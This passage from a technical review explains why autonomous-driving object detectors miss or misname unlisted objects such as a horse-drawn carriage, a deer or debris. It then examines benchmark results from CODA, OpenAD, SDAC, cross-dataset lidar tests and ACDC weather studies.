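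The confidence threshold then removes detections that score below it. Bunel and colleagues used 0.5, which would remove the carriage when it scores 0.26 and keep it when it scores 0.82. A lower threshold would keep more unlisted objects, but it would let through more boxes on shadows, posters and other things a car shouldn't brake for.

The last filter is non-maximum suppression, which removes duplicates. Detectors often draw several boxes around one object, so the software keeps the most confident box and deletes others of the same class that overlap it too much. Suppose the carriage partly hides a parked car, and the detector labels both "car", with confidence 0.95 for the real car and 0.82 for the carriage. If each box is 100 pixels square and one is 30 pixels to the side of the other, their overlap, measured as intersection over union (IoU), is 0.54. At a typical limit of 0.5, the software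 deletes the carriage's box as a duplicate. The planner then receives the parked car's box but not the box for the carriage, which is the object in the way.

Faster R-CNN also drops very small boxes and returns at most 100 in total, so it could miss a distant animal or a piece of cargo. Ilyas and colleagues point out that a segmentation network can't lose an object this way, because it scores every pixel.

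### Detectors that score each class separately

One-stage detectors skip the proposal stage and classify a dense grid of candidate boxes. Some, such as SSD, still use softmax with a background class. Others, such as RetinaNet, score each class separately and convert each score into a probability with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−*s*)). These probabilities don't have to add up to 1. Dhamija and colleagues give the example of a person sitting on a chair with a cat on their lap, where one region contains three objects.

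Scoring each class separately removes the forced choice. Suppose the carriage scores −3 for car, −4 for pedestrian and −5 for cyclist. Softmax over those three classes alone would give "car" a probability of 0.67. With separate scoring, the probabilities are 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, in the same order, so the detector draws no box. But the carriage might also score 2 for car, which gives a probability of 0.88, and no background class competes with it.

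Dhamija and colleagues explain the weakness with the idea of open-space risk, the risk of accepting inputs far from any training example. A simple yes-or-no classifier for cars learns a boundary between cars and the negative examples it has seen. The "car" side of that boundary can extend indefinitely, so the classifier may label an object a car even if it isn't close to any car in the training data.

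The early YOLO detectors, another one-stage family, added an objectness score, presented as the probability that a box contained a listed object, and multiplied it by the class scores. If objectness is 0.9 and the "car" score is 0.8, the final confidence is 0.72. Dhamija and colleagues found that objectness was also high for many unlisted objects, so it didn't reliably filter them out.

Unlabelled objects are negative examples for these detectors too. The detectors have no background score to raise, so training lowers the scores for the listed classes instead. Wu and colleagues used this effect deliberately. They took a YOLOv10 detector trained on BDD100K and trained it further with about 2,000 photographs of unlisted objects that resembled the listed classes, all treated as background. On 1,000 test images of similar but unlisted objects, the number of false boxes fell from 701 to 133. On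 another 1,000 images, with objects unlike the listed classes or no recognisable object, it fell from 666 to 85. Accuracy on the listed classes dropped by about one percentage point.

Wu and colleagues count this as a safety improvement because they aim to stop detectors from giving objects false names. For a car approaching a carriage, though, it may mean that the carriage goes undetected instead of being misnamed. Bunel and colleagues argue that false detections are the more serious problem in driving and that a vehicle's other sensors can help balance the two kinds of error. Their argument is reasonable for a false box on an empty road but much weaker for a solid object in the lane, where even a wrongly named box gives the planner something to avoid. It also depends on the other sensors having software that reports objects outside the class list.

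### Demonstrations since 2020

Researchers knew before 2020 that image classifiers could be overconfident, but had paid less attention to detectors, partly because the background class was supposed to deal with unlisted objects. Dhamija and colleagues were the first to define the problem formally for detectors and propose a test for it. Their opening pictures show elephants, clocks, scissors and wrenches, none of which belong to the 20 classes they had trained the detectors on. Faster R-CNN returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.96 and "horse" with 0.93, and RetinaNet returned "cow" with 0.77.

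Dhamija and colleagues mainly criticised the standard benchmarks. A false box lowers a detector's precision whether it lies on an elephant or on a patch of wall, and the benchmarks reported no separate figure for unlisted objects. The researchers argued that the benchmarks therefore overestimated real-world performance. They also thought it unrealistic to expect a background class to solve the problem, since no dataset can include every kind of object a detector should reject.

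Joseph and colleagues based their detector on Faster R-CNN because, they report, it did better than RetinaNet and YOLO in the 2020 study. Those designs are now old, but Wu and colleagues' 701 false boxes came from a YOLO model released in 2024, so newer designs have not removed the error.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception* (Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues, 2020) gives a clearer example from traffic. The researchers trained a network on nuScenes, whose images come from Boston and Singapore, to sort small pictures of single objects into ten classes. It classified about 89 per cent of the nuScenes test pictures correctly. When given a picture of a Fiaker, a horse-drawn carriage that carries tourists around Vienna, it classified the carriage as a car with high softmax confidence.

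The researchers had already tried to prevent such errors. During training, a second network generated artificial pictures near the boundaries between classes, and the classifier was trained to give every class equal probability for these pictures. This seems to have helped with a beer bike, a pedal-powered bar found in some German cities, because the classifier's confidence was low enough for the bike to count as unfamiliar. It didn't help with the carriage, although a different score calculated from the same network did flag it.

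The carriage is a single picture, so it can't show how often such errors occur. The network was also only a classifier. It received a picture already cropped around an object and had no background class, so it couldn't miss the carriage. A complete detector trained on the same data might have labelled the carriage a car, boxed only the horse, or returned nothing.

Lidar detectors make similar mistakes. Huang and colleagues trained one on KITTI to find cars, pedestrians and cyclists. It labelled a bicycle rack as a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.86 and a signboard as one with 0.74. When the researchers inserted unlisted objects into KITTI scenes, several models misidentified the same ones, so a second detector trained on similar data may not catch the first one's errors. Because the researchers selected objects that a detector had already misidentified, their collection can't show how common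 the problem is.

### Whether a wrong name matters

It is tempting to regard misnaming as the harmless error. If a car stops for a carriage, it may not matter that the software labelled it a car. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The detector draws a box around the object and continues to do so from one image to the next.
2. The box covers the whole object.
3. The planner responds safely to every box, whatever its class.
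4. The planner can avoid the object without knowing how that kind of object moves.

If all four are true, the wrong name makes no difference to safety. Each of them can fail.

A detector can draw a box around an object in one image and miss the object in the next. In the earlier example, the carriage was reported as a car as long as its background score stayed below 3.9. If that score varies between 3.5 and 4.3 as the carriage turns, the confidence for "car" varies between 0.59 and 0.41, and the box appears in some images but not others. Tracking software can bridge short gaps, but the object's label may also change, as it did several times before an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

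A wrong label can also affect the bounding box. Bunel and colleagues explain that Faster R-CNN calculates a separate box adjustment for each class. If it labels a horse-drawn carriage a car, it applies the adjustment it learned from cars. The resulting box may fit the carriage but leave out the horses, so the planner may treat the space they occupy as free.

There are good reasons, including traffic law, for a car's planning software to treat classes differently. Huang and colleagues warn that a car could brake hard or swerve dangerously if it labelled a bicycle rack as a pedestrian. The car would avoid the rack, but a vehicle close behind might not stop in time after the unnecessary braking.

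The most serious problem is predicting movement, because a predictor may use an object's class to forecast its path. Nitsch and colleagues suggest that a classifier trained only on road users might confidently label a deer as a car. Suppose the deer is standing four metres from the path of a self-driving car travelling at 54 km/h. The motion predictor will probably forecast that the stationary "car" will stay where it is, so the planner is unlikely to slow the self-driving car.

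When the car is 20 metres away, the deer starts running at 5 metres per second, reaches the car's path 0.8 seconds later and stops there. If the software takes half a second to respond and the car then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs almost 24 metres to stop and hits the deer. If the software had recognised the deer as an animal, the planner might already have slowed the car to 8 metres per second, and the car would then have needed less than 9 metres to stop.

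However, predictors update their forecasts several times a second using the object's measured movement, so a wrong assumption doesn't last long once the object starts to move. The learned vectors that Waymo's newer predictor appears to receive might also preserve some of the difference between a deer and a car. The remaining danger is mainly in the first second or so of an unexpected movement. Huang and colleagues, like Bunel and colleagues, tested detectors rather than complete vehicles, so neither study measured how much a wrong class worsens a forecast or how often that would cause a collision.

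A wrong label does the least harm when the object moves steadily and is about the size and shape of the things it is mistaken for. A horse-drawn carriage moving along in its lane comes close to this when it is labelled as a car, provided the bounding box includes the horses. If the carriage stops at a junction, however, a predictor that treats it as a car may predict that it will pull away faster than horses can, and a planner that relies on this prediction may leave too little room behind it. A wrong label is most clearly harmful for animals standing beside the road, because a label such as "car" removes the main reason to slow down before they move.

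## Measured performance on objects outside the class list

In 2022, researchers at Huawei and two Chinese universities published *CODA*, the first large test of street detectors on real objects outside their class lists. It contains 1,500 road scenes in which annotators drew boxes around 5,937 unusual objects. Closed-set detectors with an average recall (AR) of 40 to 53 on their own test images scored 5 to 13 on these objects. The class list accounts for only part of this drop, and later tests, in simulation and with newer detectors, help to separate the causes.

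### How the CODA team chose its objects

The scenes come from three existing datasets: 1,057 from ONCE, 309 from KITTI and 134 from nuScenes. To be included, an object had to block a possible path of the car or be about to. It also had to fall outside the six classes that SODA10M's annotators use (pedestrian, cyclist, car, truck, tram and tricycle) or be an unusual example of one of them.

The annotators sorted the objects into 34 classes. More than 90% of the objects belong to classes outside SODA10M's six, which the team calls novel classes. Most are cones, barriers and similar traffic equipment, which tend to stand in rows, though there are also dogs and pushchairs. A detector could therefore do well on CODA and still miss every dog. The team later enlarged the collection, and Embacher and colleagues list a version with 9,768 images and 43 classes. The scores below are for the original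 1,500 scenes.

KITTI and nuScenes already had boxes around some unusual objects, so the team chose from those. For ONCE, which has a million scenes, software used lidar to find candidate objects, then discarded those in the background and those that an existing detector had boxed as a common class. People examined the remaining tenth of the scenes and kept about a thousand.

The last discard used a Cascade R-CNN, a relative of Faster R-CNN that refines its boxes in several steps. Huawei had trained it on millions of private scenes similar to ONCE's. About three-quarters of CODA's objects come from ONCE, so most of the test consists of objects that this detector had already missed. The same step removed unlisted objects that the detector had misnamed, such as a handcart boxed as a car. CODA therefore contains too many missed objects and too few misnamed ones to show how common each error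 is on the road.

### Results on CODA

CODA's annotators boxed only the unusual objects. An ordinary car in the next lane has no box, so a detector would lose precision by reporting it correctly. The team therefore scored recall, which ignores extra boxes. Recall is the right measure for such a dataset, but it doesn't show how often a detector would make a car brake unnecessarily.

The main score also doesn't depend on which label the detector gives an object. A box around a dog counts as a hit whether the detector labels it "pedestrian" or "car", so wrong labels can't explain the low scores. For most of these objects, the detectors drew no box or one that fitted badly.

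| Detector | Training data | AR on its own test images | AR on all CODA objects | AR on common classes | AR on novel classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | SODA10M | 51.6 | 8.3 | 27.2 | – |
| RetinaNet | SODA10M | 50.7 | 11.9 | 28.7 | – |
| RetinaNet | BDD100K | 40.4 | 12.8 | 27.5 | 9.7 |
| Sparse R-CNN | Waymo | 49.8 | 10.1 | 29.5 | 7.6 |
| ORE (open-world) | SODA10M | 59.7 | 8.3 | 18.5 | 3.4 |

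RetinaNet trained on BDD100K has the best result of any detector, at 12.8. Closed-set detectors trained on SODA10M have no score for novel classes because the team counted all their boxes as predictions of common classes.

The reported drops of 30% to 50% are in percentage points. Recall for Cascade R-CNN trained on SODA10M fell from 51.6 to 8.3, a drop of 43.3 points and a relative loss of 84%. Across six closed-set designs and three training sets, the relative loss ranges from 68% to 89%.

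At an IoU threshold of 0.5 alone, the same Cascade R-CNN found 15.5% of the objects. The best detector at that threshold, the RetinaNet trained on SODA10M, found a quarter. The RetinaNet trained on BDD100K had an AR of 21.0 on large objects and 4.1 on small ones. Missing a distant cone is less alarming than missing something that fills the lane, but even 21.0 is about half the detector's normal score.

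Cascade R-CNN also scored lower on classes it was trained to find, so the class list does not explain all of the loss. It scored 27.2 on CODA's common classes, 24 points below its result on its own test images. The objects in these classes are pedestrians and vehicles that the CODA team chose for being odd or hard to detect. There are fewer than 600 of them, so this score is less certain than the overall one.

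The way the team selected scenes from ONCE probably lowers the scores too. Cascade R-CNN's AR was 5.6 on the ONCE scenes and 8.3 overall, so it must have been about 16 on the objects from KITTI and nuScenes. This gap is hard to attribute to an unfamiliar country, because both ONCE and SODA10M were recorded in Chinese cities. But the mix of objects differs between the sources, so the selection may not be the only reason.

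ORE, Joseph and colleagues' open-world version of Faster R-CNN, is designed to label such objects "unknown". It scored 8.3 overall, slightly better than the 6.8 of an ordinary Faster R-CNN trained on SODA10M. The gain may not come from its ability to report unknowns, though, because the CODA team trained the two models with different software and ORE also scored far higher on SODA10M's own test images.

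ORE scored just 3.4 on novel classes, where a box counts only if ORE labels it "unknown". ORE needs labelled examples to learn how the scores of known and unknown objects differ. According to the paper's appendix, the team used all of CODA for both this step and the test, so even this figure is generous.

### Whether a longer class list helps

Detectors trained on BDD100K did best on CODA, particularly on novel classes. The CODA team attributes this to BDD100K having the longest class list of the three training sets. The averages across the six closed-set designs seem to support this explanation.

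| Training data | Classes used | Mean AR on CODA | Mean AR with at most ten boxes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 3 | 7.4 | 4.6 |
| SODA10M | 6 | 8.1 | 4.8 |
| BDD100K | 10 | 10.4 | 4.3 |

In the last column, which allows only ten boxes per image, BDD100K's detectors lose their lead. They do worse than SODA10M's in five of the six designs, and worse than Waymo's in five. This suggests that much of their lead in the earlier columns comes from lower-ranked boxes. The cap can also penalise a detector that has learned to report traffic lights and signs, because those may fill all ten boxes and leave none for the unusual object.

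RetinaNet's lead over the other designs has a similar weakness. When trained on SODA10M, it returned an average of 86 boxes per image, while Cascade R-CNN returned 21. When both were limited to ten boxes per image, RetinaNet scored 5.4 and Cascade R-CNN scored 5.5.

A more basic problem with the result for novel classes is that the BDD100K detectors were partly finding objects they had been trained to find. "Novel" means outside SODA10M's list, so the group includes buses, motorcycles, bicycles, traffic lights and traffic signs, which are all on BDD100K's list. The result is a good reason to add a class that a car needs to recognise, but it doesn't show that a longer list helps with objects still missing from it.

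Waymo is the only other training set with closed-set scores for novel classes. The CODA team counted Waymo's broad "vehicle" class in both the common and the novel group. This favours detectors trained on Waymo, yet they scored lower than those trained on BDD100K in all six detector designs.

The two training sets differ in more than their class lists. BDD100K has about five times as many labelled images as SODA10M, which probably helps detectors trained on it. SODA10M's images come from Chinese cities, as do most of CODA's scenes, which should help detectors trained on SODA10M. These influences can't be separated from the effect of the class list in CODA's results.

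A controlled experiment would use the same images, network design and training time for every detector, and allow each the same number of predicted boxes. Only the labels would differ. For example, one detector would train with the labels for animals and another without them. The test would use objects outside both detectors' class lists.

### Experiments that change only the labels

In *What leads to generalization of object proposals?*, Wang, Mahajan and Ramanathan (2020) used Open Images, a large collection of everyday photographs. They set aside 50 classes for testing, including dogs, trucks and motorcycles, and trained a Faster R-CNN detector on 432 others. They then gave the same boxes progressively broader labels, for example "vehicle" instead of "taxi", and retrained the detector each time.

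| Number of class names in training | AR on the 50 unseen classes |
|---|---|
| 1 ("object") | 61.7 |
| 86 | 63.4 |
| 270 | 63.7 |
| 398 | 65.2 |
| 432 | 64.2 |

Longer lists of class names improved results slightly, up to a point. The best and worst results differ by only 3.5 points, even though the longest list has 432 times as many names as the shortest. If this result also holds for street scenes, Waymo loses little of its ability to find unfamiliar objects by labelling every vehicle simply as "vehicle".

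In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues removed whole classes while keeping the totals at 920,000 images and 5.2 million boxes. Training on 100 classes, chosen to cover the variety of shapes in the full set, reduced recall on the unseen classes by 4% to 5%. With 200 classes, the loss was less than 1%. The images changed along with the classes, so this comparison is less controlled than the first.

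The effect of removing classes from the training data depended heavily on which classes were removed. Recall for vehicles fell sharply when the data contained no vehicles. Removing animals did less harm, apparently because the data still contained many toy animals. Street recordings have few such substitutes. Training data made up of cars, cyclists and pedestrians contains almost nothing shaped like a sheep.

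*DeepProposal* (2015) reports an older experiment with a similar result. Trained on five classes picked at random from COCO, the method found 56% of objects at an IoU of 0.5. With more classes, up to 80, it found about 59% or 60%. A survey from the same year, *What makes for effective detection proposals?*, treats it as a key assumption that training on enough categories lets a detector find others, as training on cats and dogs might prepare it for other animals. These experiments support that assumption, provided the categories are varied enough.

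None of these experiments used street images, and there are two reasons to expect a short class list to do more harm in driving. First, the classes on a driving list can be much more alike. Five random COCO classes might be a cat, a chair, a pizza, a kite and a bus, which have far less in common than a car, a van, a truck, a bus and a tram. Second, Wang and colleagues left out training images that contained any of the 50 test classes, so their detector didn't learn to treat those objects as background, whereas a street detector often learns to treat unlisted objects that way.

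The experiments suggest that new classes help a detector find other unlisted objects mainly when they add new shapes. Drawing boxes around dogs and wheelchairs should therefore help a street detector more than labelling vans and cars separately, although a test on driving data would have to confirm this.

Wang and colleagues also found that RetinaNet scored 2.4 points lower than Faster R-CNN on classes in the training data and 3.5 points lower on unseen classes. RetinaNet scored higher on CODA, and this reversal is another reason to suspect that its lead there came largely from its extra boxes.

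### Trucks, cones and a person on the ground

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SDAC*, used the driving simulator CARLA to add unlisted objects without changing the cameras or the weather. Their training images contain only cars, people, motorcycles and bicycles on clear days. One set of 377 test images adds a truck or a bus to each scene, and another set of 375 adds one to three small obstacles, such as boxes and traffic cones.

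ORE was tested again, along with OpenDet, a newer detector that can also report unknown objects. Both did well on the four known classes, with an average precision (AP) of about 81 at an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.5. ORE's AP for unknown objects was practically zero on both test sets, even though it had again received examples from those sets in advance. OpenDet's AP was 55.5 on trucks and buses but only 5.3 on the small obstacles.

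The two test sets also produced different kinds of error. ORE mislabelled 284 of the 377 trucks and buses as known classes. It did the same with fewer than 80 of the small obstacles, out of at least 375, and probably missed most of the others. This fits the tendency described earlier, since a truck shares far more features with a car than a cardboard box does. The obstacles were also much smaller, so ORE may have missed them partly because of their size and not only because of their unfamiliar shape.

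OpenDet had a much better AP but still misnamed 252 of the trucks and buses. It must have drawn two boxes around some of them, one labelled "unknown" and the other labelled as a known class such as "car". The planning software would then have to choose between the two labels.

Most worryingly, the detectors did badly on people lying down, even though "person" was a listed class. Gong and colleagues also created accident scenes with an overturned vehicle and a person lying on the road in front of the car. Faster R-CNN's AP for people in these scenes was 0.2 out of 100, and two newer designs scored no higher than 0.3. All the labelled people in the training images were standing, and training on upright people alone was evidently not enough. Adding rotated and flipped copies of the training images raised Faster R-CNN's AP to 21.7, but the other two reached only 7.2 and 6.1.

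SDAC is more useful for comparing errors than for estimating how often they occur on real roads. A simulator has a limited set of objects, and its people and vehicles are simpler than real ones.

### Finding an object and naming it

*OpenAD* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses real recordings, partly because of these limits of simulation. The researchers selected 2,000 scenes from Argoverse 2, KITTI, nuScenes, ONCE and Waymo, each containing at least one unusual object that the original annotators left unlabelled. The researchers added boxes for 6,597 such objects and kept 13,164 existing boxes for common ones. The objects belong to 206 classes and include open manhole covers, concrete blocks and bicycles hanging from the backs of cars. Unlike CODA, OpenAD has 3D boxes as well as image boxes.

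OpenAD also defines success differently. A detector must put its box in the right place and give the object nearly the right name. OpenAD compares names using CLIP, a model that turns text into lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar. In the results below, the similarity must be at least 0.9, where identical names score 1.

The specialised detectors in the table were trained on nuScenes, using its ten scored classes. An object is "listed" if its class is in the nuScenes training data and "unlisted" if it isn't.

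| Detector | Type of box | Listed, nuScenes scenes | Unlisted, nuScenes scenes | Listed, other scenes | Unlisted, other scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-DETR (specialised) | image | 45.4 | 0.0 | 26.1 | 0.0 |
| YOLO-World v2 (open-vocabulary) | image | 18.7 | 10.2 | 20.6 | 7.3 |
| GenerateU (writes its own names) | image | 12.7 | 7.2 | 18.8 | 7.3 |
| BEVFusion (specialised), camera and lidar | 3D | 59.9 | 0.0 | 20.6 | 0.0 |
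| GenerateU plus 3D converter, camera only | 3D | 11.4 | 3.6 | 15.2 | 3.7 |
| GenerateU plus 3D converter, camera and lidar | 3D | 14.5 | 11.2 | 26.5 | 17.0 |

All the figures are average recall. The image and 3D scores aren't comparable, because a 3D box counts as correctly placed if its centre lies within a set distance of the true centre, with thresholds ranging from half a metre to four metres.

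OpenAD's scoring makes zeros almost inevitable for specialised detectors on unlisted objects. A detector with ten classes can't output the label "manhole cover", so it gets no credit for one even if its box fits perfectly. The same box would count on CODA. OpenAD's zeros therefore show only that these detectors can't name unlisted objects, not how many of those objects they could have boxed.

An open-vocabulary detector's score also depends on its prompt. YOLO-World looks for the names its users supply, and Xia and colleagues supplied the common classes of the five datasets, plus "object that affects traffic" and "others". If an object's name wasn't on that list, YOLO-World had little chance of matching it closely enough. A longer prompt might have raised its recall, but it might also have produced more false boxes. GenerateU, which doesn't need a prompt, still scored only about 7.

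Xia and colleagues found that open-world detectors also draw many boxes that a driver would ignore, such as boxes around the sky or several boxes around parts of one object. YOLO-World's AP over the whole benchmark was 10.2, compared with 16.2 for Co-DETR. The researchers conclude that open-world detectors can't yet replace specialised ones, and they got better results by combining the two.

Errors in OpenAD's labels may explain some of the misses. People placed and checked the boxes, but a multimodal model, which takes both images and text, suggested the names. Xia and colleagues estimate that the model was right about 90% of the time overall and 65% on 30 especially hard examples. Such models had trouble with open manholes and fallen wires and, according to the appendix to *OpenAD*, tended to name another object nearby instead.

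The researchers say that people verified every stage of the labelling, but Embacher and colleagues noticed duplicate traffic-cone classes, so some inconsistencies remained. The total of 206 classes is therefore probably too high. Comparing names by meaning should match some of these duplicates, but a threshold of 0.9 is strict. A detector could box a cone correctly, call it a "cone" and still be marked wrong if the label is "Construction Cone".

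It is less clear whether open-world detectors fail mainly because they can't name objects or because they can't locate them. GenerateU produces the same image boxes and names whether or not the converter has lidar data. Adding lidar raised recall on unlisted objects outside nuScenes from 3.7 to 17.0, so poor distance estimates must have caused most of the camera-only version's extra misses.

*OV3D-Bench* (2026) compares seven open-vocabulary detectors that estimate 3D boxes from camera images, and measures how well they locate objects separately from how well they name them. It identifies vocabulary as the main cause of failure, the opposite of OpenAD's result. The difference may come from the detectors. OpenAD's converter had learned to judge distance only from nuScenes and its ten common classes, so its training gave it little basis for estimating the size and shape of a concrete block.

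## Known classes in unfamiliar places, weather and cameras

A detector can also fail on classes it has learned to find. The CODA results included such failures, but on pedestrians and vehicles that the team had picked for being odd or hard to detect. Other researchers have trained a network on one dataset and tested it on ordinary cars and people from another. This tests for covariate shift, a change in appearance alone. But two datasets usually differ in several ways at once, which may include the size of the cars, the density of the traffic, the weather and the make of the sensors.

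### A German-trained detector in America

In the clearest early experiment, *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained the same lidar detector, PointRCNN, separately on five datasets and tested each version on all five. (This is a different Wang from the one who varied the number of class names.) They scored only cars, and a box had to reach an IoU of 0.7 to count. The table gives average precision (AP) for the easiest cars, which were within 30 metres and largely unobstructed. In each pair, the first figure is for boxes compared from above, ignoring height, and the second is for boxes compared in 3D.

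| Trained on | Recorded in | Tested on KITTI | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Karlsruhe | 88.0 / 82.5 | 45.2 / 11.9 |
| Argoverse | Miami, Pittsburgh | 69.5 / 33.9 | 83.8 / 40.2 |
| nuScenes | Boston, Singapore | 49.7 / 13.4 | 78.8 / 36.7 |
| Lyft | Palo Alto | 74.3 / 39.4 | 87.0 / 64.7 |
| Waymo | San Francisco, Mountain View, Phoenix | 51.9 / 13.1 | 90.1 / 85.3 |

The detector trained in Karlsruhe has a 3D score of 11.9 on Waymo's streets, compared with 85.3 for the one trained on those streets. The drop is almost as large for a detector trained on Waymo's streets and tested in Karlsruhe. These scores are for nearby cars in plain view, which a self-driving car should find most easily.

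However, the detector had found most of these cars but drawn badly fitting boxes around them. When Wang and colleagues lowered the IoU threshold on KITTI below about 0.4, the versions trained elsewhere did about as well as the one trained on KITTI.

Average car dimensions show why. The mean box in KITTI is 1.62 metres wide, 1.53 high and 3.89 long, and the mean box in Waymo is 2.11 by 1.79 by 4.80. Suppose a detector finds an average Waymo car, gets its position and direction exactly right, and draws an average KITTI box. The smaller box lies entirely inside the true one, so the IoU is simply the smaller size divided by the larger:

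- From above, 1.62 × 3.89 = 6.30 square metres and 2.11 × 4.80 = 10.13, so the IoU is 0.62.
- In 3D, the volumes are 9.64 and 18.13 cubic metres, so the IoU is 0.53.

Both fall short of 0.7, so the benchmark counts the car as missed and the box as a false detection. The threshold leaves little room for error in 3D. A box fails if its length, width and height are each more than about 11% too small.

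Whether such an error matters depends on the manoeuvre. A self-driving car following another vehicle mainly needs the position of that vehicle's rear, which the lidar measures directly. A box that is 49 centimetres too narrow leaves about 25 centimetres of the vehicle outside it on each side, which could matter when the self-driving car passes it in a narrow street.

### How far a size correction goes

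A lidar sensor measures only the near side of a car, so the detector has to estimate the rest from the cars in its training data. Wang and colleagues tried several ways of correcting that estimate for the detector trained on KITTI.

| Correction | AP on Waymo, from above / 3D |
|---|---|
| None | 45.2 / 11.9 |
| Add the difference in mean size to every predicted box | 86.1 / 16.2 |
| Resize the KITTI training cars using sales figures, then retrain | 66.7 / 22.8 |
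| Resize the KITTI training cars using Waymo's mean sizes, then retrain | 84.6 / 53.3 |
| Retrain with ten labelled Waymo scenes | 87.4 / 70.9 |
| Give each detected car its true size | 90.3 / 77.1 |
| For comparison, train on Waymo from the start | 90.1 / 85.3 |

Giving each detected car its true size recovers 65 of the 73 points lost in 3D, which is good evidence that size accounts for most of the drop. This correction cannot be used on the road, where the true sizes are not available. The practical method resizes both the boxes and the lidar points inside them, and it recovers 41 points without any labels from Waymo. Simply adding the size difference to the detector's output works well when measured from above but hardly at all in 3D. Wang and colleagues suggest that this overcorrects, because the detector already adjusts its boxes slightly for larger cars.

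Using ten labelled scenes worked better than any correction based on averages. This suggests that a little labelling could fix the problem, at least for a common class such as cars. Ten street scenes will usually contain plenty of cars but may contain no wheelchair users.

The paper attributes the size difference mainly to national taste in cars, noting that America's best-selling vehicle is a five-metre pickup and Germany's is a four-metre hatchback. Taste can't be the whole explanation, because Lyft recorded its data in Palo Alto, which borders Mountain View, yet its average car is 20 centimetres narrower than Waymo's. Waymo's annotators give every vehicle the same label, so lorries and buses raise the average. The two annotation teams may also have drawn their boxes differently.

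The results with sales figures support this. On Lyft, resizing with sales figures raised the 3D score from 51.8 to 69.9, close to the 73.3 reached with Lyft's own averages. On Waymo, the same method reached only 22.8. Sales figures reflect the cars people buy, so they can't correct for what an annotation team counts as a car. Part of the apparent difference between Germany and America therefore comes from how the data was labelled.

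The size result also applies mainly to cars. Wang and colleagues found that average pedestrian size varies less between datasets, so they expected correcting it to help less.

### What a different sensor changes

The five datasets also use different lidar units. KITTI's has 64 laser beams and nuScenes' has 32, while Waymo combines five sensors and records about ten times as many points per car as nuScenes. Wang and colleagues trained a separate network to predict which dataset a car came from using only the lidar points on the car, and the network was almost always right. A detector could in principle learn these differences too.

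Some cross-tests isolate this effect better than others. At 30 to 50 metres, the detector trained on nuScenes had a bird's-eye-view average precision of 17.1 on nuScenes and 69.4 on Waymo. It did better on the unfamiliar streets because Waymo's denser lidar gave it more points. Wang and colleagues conclude that sensor quality matters more in testing than in training.

A denser sensor doesn't always help, though. A second detector, PIXOR, scored 9.8 when it was trained on Waymo and tested on KITTI. It scored 28.6 after the researchers made the number of points in the two datasets more similar. But the same adjustment lowered the KITTI-trained version's score on Waymo from 28.3 to 13.4.

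The best evidence on how camera mounting affects recognition comes from WildDash 2, a collection of dashcam images. In *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Zendel, Schörghuber and colleagues labelled the images by visual hazard and measured panoptic quality, a score that combines how many objects and surfaces a network finds with how well it outlines them. A dirty windscreen or reflections in the glass lowered the score by 28.7%, about as much as darkness did (28.4%). After further training on WildDash 2 images, darkness lowered the score by only 11.0%, but the windscreen problems still lowered it by 26.3%. The collection has almost no images with strong lens distortion, so it can't be used to test how a different lens would affect the network.

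### Roads that the usual datasets underrepresent

Zendel and colleagues took the 5,032 scenes in WildDash 2 from public videos recorded in more than 150 countries. More than 2,000 of the images come from regions that driving datasets have tended to neglect, such as Africa, the Middle East and Oceania. The researchers also relabelled the vehicles in older datasets. Among those labelled "car", they found 2,654 pickups in Mapillary Vistas, which draws on streets worldwide, but only 12 in Cityscapes. Training on Cityscapes therefore gives a network almost no examples of pickups, which are common in much of the world.

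To measure the benefit of wider coverage, the researchers trained one network on Mapillary Vistas alone and gave a second network extra training on a mixture of Vistas and WildDash 2. The extra training raised panoptic quality on WildDash 2 from 37.6 to 42.2 and lowered it on Vistas from 35.1 to 34.1. The gain is modest and can't be attributed to geography alone, because Vistas is already international and WildDash 2 is weighted towards difficult images.

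India has received the most attention of the countries that early datasets left out. Varma, Subramanian and colleagues (*IDD*, 2018) labelled 10,004 images from 182 drives on Indian roads, where lanes are often unclear and drivers follow the rules less strictly. They expanded the Cityscapes class list to suit these roads, and they report that the leading segmentation methods of the time were much less accurate on these images than on Cityscapes.

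Low accuracy in a new country may be due to harder streets rather than training data from the wrong place. *IDD-3D* (Dokania, Abdul Hafez and colleagues, 2023) presents lidar and camera data recorded in Hyderabad, where a single moment often contains 50 to 60 labelled objects or more. It notes that 20 to 30 counts as dense traffic in other datasets. Vehicles drive so close together that they hide whatever is behind them, and most of the labelled objects are within 25 metres of the car.

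Even detectors trained on data from these crowded junctions had trouble recognising pedestrians. Their AP was between 65 and 70 for cars but between 19 and 29 for pedestrians, although a pedestrian's box needed an IoU of only 0.3 to count as correct.

Training first on data from other places helped little once a detector was also trained on data from Hyderabad. Starting with nuScenes raised one detector's average precision for vehicles from 71.2 to 73.9, while starting with KITTI lowered another's from 73.0 to 72.5. Dokania and colleagues suggest that the categories and lidar data in these earlier datasets differ too much from those in the Hyderabad data to help more.

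### Fog, night, rain and snow

Weather is easier to study separately, because researchers can return to the same street on a clear day. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) did this in Switzerland for *ACDC*, labelling 4,006 images taken in fog, rain, snow or darkness and pairing each with an image of the same place in clear daylight. ACDC uses the same 19 classes as the Cityscapes evaluation, so none of its classes are new to a network trained on Cityscapes.

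One such network, HRNet, had a mean IoU of 80.4% on Cityscapes. (In segmentation, mean IoU is the overlap between predicted and true pixels, averaged over the classes.) It scored 35.3% on ACDC, and 20.6% on the ACDC night images alone. Another HRNet, trained on ACDC, scored 75.0% on that dataset, so its images contain enough information for a network to do much better.

The 45-point drop should not be attributed to weather alone, because the country and the camera changed too. Schmidt and colleagues kept both the same when they added artificial fog to German scenes, and a different network still scored 68.5% in the densest fog. HRNet scored 38.4% in ACDC's real fog. Real fog may be harder than artificial fog, but some of the difference probably comes from the unfamiliar streets and camera.

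Sakaridis and colleagues also ran a cleaner test. They trained each copy of another network, DeepLabv3+, on 400 images of a single condition, then tested every copy on all four conditions.

| Trained on | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, clear daylight | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 |
| ACDC fog | 68.7 | 40.7 | 63.5 | 59.1 |
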